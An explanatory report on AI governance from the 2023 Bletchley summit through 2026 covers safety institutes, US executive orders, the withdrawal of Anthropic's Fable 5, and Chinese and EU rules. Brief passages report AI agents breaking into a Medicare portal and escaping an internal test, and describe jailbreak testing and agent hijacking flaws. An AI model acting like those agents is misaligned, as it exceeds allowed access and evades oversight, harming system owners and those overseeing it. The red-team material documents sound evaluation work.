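Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, complained that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety. He thought it unwise to let them judge their own models, because they did not always understand what the models might become capable of and were competing to build the best ones as quickly as possible. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. This is plausible for weapons, because much of what a tester needs to know about them is secret.

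He also argued against rushing to pass laws, partly because his government would always presume in favour of innovation and partly because lawmakers did not yet fully understand the technology. The government would therefore study the models first. He said Britain had already put more money into AI safety than any other country, and the new AI Safety Institute would test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme dangers.

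This argument is good against detailed rules, such as a list of safeguards that every model must have, but much weaker against a law requiring developers to submit each new model for testing, because Parliament could have passed one without understanding the models. If competition leads companies to test too little, it may also lead them to give government testers too little time. Getting the companies' consent was certainly quicker than passing an Act of Parliament, and Sunak could have answered that the most important developers were American, that British law had limited power over them, and that he already had their agreement.

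Critics attacked the speech on different grounds. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), warned that extrapolation is "a very inexact process", which is a reason to doubt forecasts of long-term danger. According to the Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023), unions and experts thought Sunak's light-touch approach was failing to protect workers. The newspaper also reported that he wanted to treat AI's dangers as on a par with pandemics and nuclear weapons. He had quoted the extinction statement, which makes that comparison, but he also told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk of extinction and said some experts thought it would never happen.

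### Who went to Bletchley Park

Sunak chose Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, for its place in the history of computing. Ministers and officials from 28 countries met there on 1–2 November with company executives, researchers and a few campaigners. The guests included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Elon Musk.

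The most disputed invitation was China's. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had asked him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied in his speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. Both Truss and Sunak had a point, because China could hardly be a trusted partner in testing for military dangers, but a general statement of concern revealed no secrets and would have carried less weight without one of the few countries able to build advanced models.

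The organisers dealt with the problem by splitting the meeting. China took part on the first day and signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day a smaller group, which Sunak called "like-minded", met without China to discuss testing.

### What the Declaration commits governments to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* set out two main tasks for its signatories. The first was to identify the risks they shared and build a scientific understanding of them. The second was for each signatory to develop its own policies in response, which could include more openness from developers, better tests and more expertise within government. The signatories also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI and to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

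The Bletchley Declaration says the developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it only encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangers. It does not require them to test anything or report to anyone. It sets no limit on acceptable risk, provides for no inspectors or penalties, and does not mention military uses of AI. It also qualifies the signatories' promises with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

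These omissions probably made the agreement possible. Sunak had wanted the first international statement on the nature of the risks, and he got one in which the United States and China both acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement helped officials who wanted to work on these risks at home, but it gave no government a reason to expect that others would restrain their own companies.

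### The separate statement on testing

The next day's agreement was narrower and more practical. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement that Britain issued as chair, names ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions. Participants accepted that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after release. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure people outside the companies did some of this work. They planned to share the results, when it was safe, with other countries where the model would be available.

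| | Bletchley Declaration | Statement on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| China | Signed | Did not take part |
| Companies | None | Ten names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
| Main subject | Understanding risks and cooperating on research | Testing models before and after release |
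| Legal duty to submit a model | None | None |

In his closing speech, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, according to City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. The written statement was more modest, and in it no company named a model it would submit, promised a minimum period of access or agreed to wait for the results. Each government's role in arranging outside tests applied mainly to models developed in its own country. Since most leading developers were American, testing before release would depend heavily on the US government.

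Eighteen of the countries that signed the Declaration, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, were not part of this second agreement. Its participants hoped to help developing countries build their own testing capacity, but until they had it, those countries would have to rely on tests designed and carried out elsewhere.

### Complaints about who was missing

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that it would exclude the communities and workers most affected by AI. They considered it a closed-door event that put too much emphasis on remote dangers. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the discussion as "broad and inclusive". Some campaigners attended, but company executives were much better represented.

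A small meeting can reach agreement more easily, and a union may have little to add to a test for knowledge of pathogens. But the participants also wanted to test for "societal" risks, and the complaint about who was left out is stronger there. Someone who represents rejected job applicants may know better than a chemist or an AI executive which failures to look for. The exclusion mattered more because companies were under no legal duty, so people who were not at the meeting could not later rely on a law to protect interests that nobody had raised there.

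### How an AI safety institute tests a model

Before launching a model, a company may give an institute access to it for a few days or weeks. Testers usually send requests to the model remotely while it runs on the company's computers. They may also receive a version without safeguards, so they can distinguish what the model can't do from what it refuses to do. Companies more rarely hand over the weights, which would let testers retrain the model or examine its internal workings but would also create another copy that could be stolen.

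Testers ask the model questions that would challenge a specialist in biology or chemistry. They also have it work as an agent on long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Red-team testers try to get past its refusals, and sometimes the institute compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. The institute then reports its findings to the company, which can fix a fault, limit who may use the model, delay the launch or do nothing. The institute may later publish some of its results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

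The time an institute has to test a model can affect its findings as much as the skill of its staff, because some faults are rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 suitable requests. If testers have time for 500 independent attempts, they have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing at least one dangerous answer. With 3,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. A criminal who uses the model after release can keep trying for months.

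Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart has the power to stop or delay a release. The British government stated from the start that its institute was not a regulator. The institute can try to persuade companies, or it can tell ministers and the public about a danger that a company has ignored. Reporting a danger this way is awkward because the testers need the same company's permission for future tests.

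### Britain's institute after 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and aimed to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including some that companies would release in 2024. It published its first results in May 2024, covering five unnamed language models. All were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Several answered chemistry and biology questions at the level of an expert with a PhD. Some solved hacking exercises meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students.

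Access came more slowly than Sunak had suggested. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their newest models before release. By January 2025, according to TIME, it had tested 16 models, but only three before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was still an achievement for a new government body with no legal powers.

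In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Sunak had promised that it would examine risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The change gave critics of the summit's priorities more reason to complain, but the institute has continued to study some effects of AI on users, such as emotional dependence.

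The institute has put its funding at £66 million a year, a large budget for this kind of work, and it pays well enough to recruit from the leading companies. Its staff's expertise has allowed it to follow changes that a body relying on companies' own reports might miss. In December 2026, for example, it found that models were becoming harder to monitor.

### The American institute and its new name

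The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long experience of measurement but is not a regulator. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after release.

The two institutes soon tested the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. The institutes published their results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model to customers on 22 October.

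The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry. It would also assess foreign models and help American companies resist what the administration considered burdensome rules abroad.

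A government institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent. CAISI could download models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and test them on its own computers. In September 2025 it reported that one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The method is sound, but an institute can use it only after a model's release, when anyone else can download the model too. CAISI also has an interest in the comparison, since promoting American AI is part of its job.

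Voluntary testing has produced some useful results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had good reason to cooperate, because the weaknesses threatened its own customers and were easy to fix. A company might be less willing to act on a finding that called for a six-month delay.

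### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

At Bletchley, the organisers announced that South Korea would host a second summit within six months and France another about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). The Seoul summit took place in May 2024. Companies made the pledges on risk limits there, and the ten countries and the EU from the Bletchley testing session agreed to link their institutes. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also promised to propose thresholds for severe risk before the French summit. China attended but did not sign the statement containing this promise.

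The network of institutes, which included Kenya but not China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The governments did not agree on risk thresholds. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 replaced "safety" in its title with "action" and devoted much of the meeting to investment and public benefit. US Vice President JD Vance told the leaders there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain wanted more practical detail on governance and national security.

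India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, signed its declaration, which contained only voluntary measures. Each host had brought in more countries or more subjects, which left less room for the dangers Sunak had wanted to discuss. Many of the newer participants had good reason to prefer this, because a country without a frontier developer has little to regulate but needs affordable access to AI and protection from its effects on jobs.

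Sunak also proposed a scientific panel, inspired by the UN's climate panel, to write a report on the state of AI science. The governments and organisations at Bletchley would nominate its members. Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The panel published an interim International AI Safety Report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full report, with advisers from about 30 countries.

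The report does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. It calls the choice they face the "evidence dilemma". They can act early and risk imposing pointless or harmful rules, or wait for better evidence and risk the harm occurring first. Sunak had chosen to gather evidence first. Waiting is less dangerous if an institute has early access to models and someone can act on what it finds.

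### Talks between the United States and China

By autumn 2026, the most important discussions between rival AI powers were taking place outside the summits. In September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but not as part of trade negotiations.

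During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel to inform each other of AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's official list, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

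According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, but the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought such steps could help stop disputes from escalating, though the visit produced no major breakthrough.

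The break-ins of 2026 show why a channel between governments could be valuable. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and companies can be slow to disclose such incidents. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia, an American ally, that its agent had broken into a Medicare portal. The channel would work much better if companies had to report break-ins to their own government quickly.

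US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had larger hopes for the November round. Before leaving for China, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This would bring China into discussions of model testing, from which the Bletchley organisers had excluded it. Exchanging methods is much easier than exchanging models, since neither country would want the other's security services to examine its best systems.

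Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed on one rule, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). As Bessent worded it, the rule would be met even if a person took only a few seconds to approve a machine's list of targets.

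Neither government has let the talks slow its competition with the other. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had already ruled out letting the dialogue "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

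## American executive orders, from reporting duties to voluntary review

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first federal requirement that American developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let developers choose whether to submit models for government review. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which no official could have done under Biden's order.

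### The reports that Biden required

In section 4.2 of his order, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two reporting duties. The first applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, roughly one that could seriously endanger security or public health, or that had shown an intention to develop one. According to the text in the Federal Register, they had to keep the government informed about:

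- training, including runs they were still planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- model weights, including who owned and held them and how the company guarded them
- red-team tests, including the results and what the company had done to make the model safer

Under the second duty, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster, even an individual, had to report its location and total computing power. Both duties applied above the order's provisional compute thresholds. The two kinds of report were more useful together, because an official who knew that a company had just built such a cluster could ask why it had reported no plans to train a model.

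The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report test results only if they had tested for any of four dangers: helping people outside governments get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself.

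Section 4.2 only required companies to report information. If a company's tests showed that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company had to report the result but could still release the model the next day. The section also imposed no general duty to report incidents, so a company whose AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers might not have had to tell anyone.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The companies would also have to make foreign resellers of their services check customers' identities. He based the rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign dealings during a declared national emergency.

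### The Defense Production Act

The duties on American developers needed a different legal basis, so Biden used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry towards defence. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used that power to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Biden's stated purpose was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure.

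Critics, including Republicans in Congress, argued that President Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act, a law about wartime supply, to supervise commercial software. The fit was awkward, since there was no shortage of such software. But the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and asking companies for information is much closer to an ordinary industrial survey than ordering them to stop selling a product. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

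In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Act to make developers report, particularly on safety tests. The department also proposed its rule for cloud companies that month. In September it proposed a second rule, which would have required developers to report every quarter. The department had adopted neither rule when Biden left office. Developers' reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned from them.

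### What survived the revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order rescinding Order 14110 and many of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He told officials to review everything the government had done under Order 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of strengthening America's dominance in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days, which the White House published that July.

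The reporting duties disappeared easily because they depended on a president's instruction. If the Commerce Department had adopted its proposed rules, Trump's officials would probably have needed longer to undo them, but final rules don't always last either. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had imposed export controls on the weights of some advanced models.

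Some parts of the policy outlasted the order because they did not depend on it alone. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the government's AI safety institute test their models, and revoking the order did not cancel those agreements. The institute also survived, with a new name and purpose. The government therefore kept some access to companies that volunteered it, but could no longer require the others to provide information.

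### An order against state laws

With the federal duties gone, state legislatures became the main source of new rules for AI. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to oppose state laws that conflicted with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) makes three complaints: 50 sets of rules are hard for companies, especially start-ups, to follow; some states require developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some laws regulate activity outside the state's borders.

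A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump used his influence over lawsuits, grants and federal regulators.

| Official or agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a review that identifies "onerous" state laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows | 90 days |
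| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that change a model's truthful answers | 90 days |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce review identifies such laws |

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except laws on child safety, most laws on data centres, and rules for states' own use of AI.

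After the order, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Discrimination is not a public-safety risk in the sense used for frontier models, but Trump had also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. State laws on frontier models rely heavily on disclosure, so a broad reading of that instruction would threaten them too.

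### How concern about danger returned

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* calls Mythos a "major driver" of government discussions about AI, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern. Officials could worry that such software might help someone break into a bank or an electricity company even if they did not accept forecasts of human extinction.

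Trump planned to sign an order in May but postponed it after companies complained of overregulation. An early outline gave the government 90 days to assess a new model, but Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, reduced this to 30 days.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) applies to a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of hacking ability. The order lets developers voluntarily ask whether a model they are developing qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. These partners might include operators of critical infrastructure who need to repair their systems before criminals get a similar model.

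The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. A company that gave the government a model on 1 March could give it to a group of banks on 31 March and release it to the public whenever it chose after that.

Much of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers. Trump told agencies to strengthen the security of government networks within 30 days and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Prosecutors were to give priority to cases against people who used AI to break into computers.

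The order leaves out much of the earlier concern about AI, including biological weapons and loss of control, both of which Biden's order mentioned. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety to AI security. This shift made the policy easier to accept for an administration opposed to regulation, since it could describe the work as protecting the country from attackers and leave companies free to refuse.

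The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers might not take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government collection of sensitive details about models and software flaws would attract attackers.

Trump's order included a clause stating that nothing in the section on the review authorised a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a new law or an existing one that supported it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on an existing law.

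### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use, but more safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

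Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, but those who had built Fable 5 into their own software had to replace it.

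The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared what the jailbreak enabled to a working cyber weapon. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

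Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, says the demonstration found only a few minor flaws, all of them already known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It says that before the launch, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and others worked with the company and spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release new ones.

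If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could use one of those instead. But a few minor flaws in one demonstration do not show the limit of what someone could do with the same trick. The government could have answered this by publishing its evidence or explaining what standard a model had to meet, but the letter did not specify the national security concern.

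Without a standard, it was also hard to dismiss the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was challenging that label in court. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

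### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

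Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to all foreigners. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An employee who handles the model's weights probably receives such technology. An ordinary user receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The export-control bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these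 rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

The government might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to working backwards from a finished piece of ordinary software to something like its original code. Programmers can do this with a lot of effort, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export.

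Rozenshtein considered the government's authority "plausible", partly because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But he wrote the day before the letter became public, and the letter restricted whole models, not particular answers. He also noted that export law had not traditionally covered remote use of American software, and that the House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to it. The Harvard essay makes the better case on the ban's legality, although a court could still give the government more latitude on national security. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the ban on 23 June.

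### How the dispute ended

The government retreated in two steps. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). His letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again, Tech Policy Press reports. The original ban had shut out some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

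On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because the president had ruled out a licence for new models four weeks earlier.

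| | Order 14110, section 4.2 | Order 14409, section 3 | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since June 2026 | 12–30 June 2026 |
| Developer's part | Must report on training, weights and tests | May offer a model for up to 30 days | Must have a licence before any foreigner uses the models |
| Main concern | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Hacking | A jailbreak of safeguards against hacking |
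| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes, in practice |
| Basis | Defense Production Act | Developer's consent | Export-control law |

The ban did not technically break Trump's order. He had written only that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licences, and another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the promise was much narrower than it sounded. Companies that relied on it were in a similar position to people who had relied on Biden's reporting duties. In both cases, the lasting power came from laws passed by Congress, and a president could change how he used those laws at any time.

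Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block a dangerous model, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for such a power and for protection against political favouritism.

### Is the voluntary review really voluntary?

OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had agreed to a broad release.

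The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies now need the government's permission in practice. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government take Anthropic's best models off the market. The article concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly warns that a president could use an unwritten power to favour friends, for example by choosing one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and excluding the other.

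The argument is persuasive about June and July, because an official's request is harder to turn down after the official has shown what can happen to a company that refuses. But one ban and one 12-day delay do not show that every developer now waits for approval. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises another objection, that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals sell competing models.

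Agencies finished the voluntary review framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. By September a coalition from the left and right was asking the government to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the only companies that had read it were large ones, and that officials had largely left out open-source developers. This makes it hard for small developers to prepare for a review.

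The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since attackers might learn from them which flaws the testers were looking for. But this does not justify hiding who makes a decision, how long a company must wait or how the company can appeal.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. The second question matters for Britain because a secret American rule could stop companies from letting the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release.

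## Laws and bills in China, the European Union and the United States

A president can revoke an executive order alone, but a law usually lasts until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. By December 2026, China, the EU and three American states had adopted binding rules for companies that develop or offer large AI models, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
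|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Prevent illegal content; assess and register many services | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | 15 August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Developers that put models on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
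| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission | As above | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
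| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers for the main duties | Much the same, with a yearly independent audit | State authorities | Not given here | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

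### China's measures on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final version as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures apply to companies that offer people in China a service that generates text, images, sound or video.

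Such a company is responsible for what its service produces. It must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or spreads harmful falsehoods. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. The measures also impose duties concerning discrimination, intellectual property and personal data.

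A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the government. Officials have applied these requirements to chatbots open to the general public. They test a model's answers before allowing its launch, so registration works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

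The final rules were considerably softer than the April draft, which Chinese companies and legal scholars had criticised.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Company must guarantee that they are true and accurate | Company must take effective steps to improve them |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Company must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
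| Correcting a model after a bad answer | Within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public in China cannot use the service |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No amount of its own; other laws apply |

Some of these changes were almost unavoidable. No company could have guaranteed that every answer was true, because language models produce likely text and sometimes get facts wrong. Most popular chatbots still needed a security assessment, so narrowing that requirement was a smaller concession than it seems. The exemption for internal use matters more for public safety. A Chinese company whose agent escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in 2026, would not have violated these measures, although it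 might have violated China's computer crime laws.

The measures mainly control content. In early 2024, officials published a technical standard to guide the assessments. It lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of forbidden, discriminatory or unlawful output. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard also includes instructions for companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for those dangers.

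China thus has more power to stop a release than any American state, but it has used that power mainly for political and social control. Officials could also use it to protect the public. They can already refuse to register a chatbot, so they could add a test for knowledge of pathogens without a new law.

### How the EU added duties for models

The European Commission wrote its 2021 draft of the AI Act for systems with a particular purpose. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that added duties for developers of foundation models of any size. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, document the remaining risks, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

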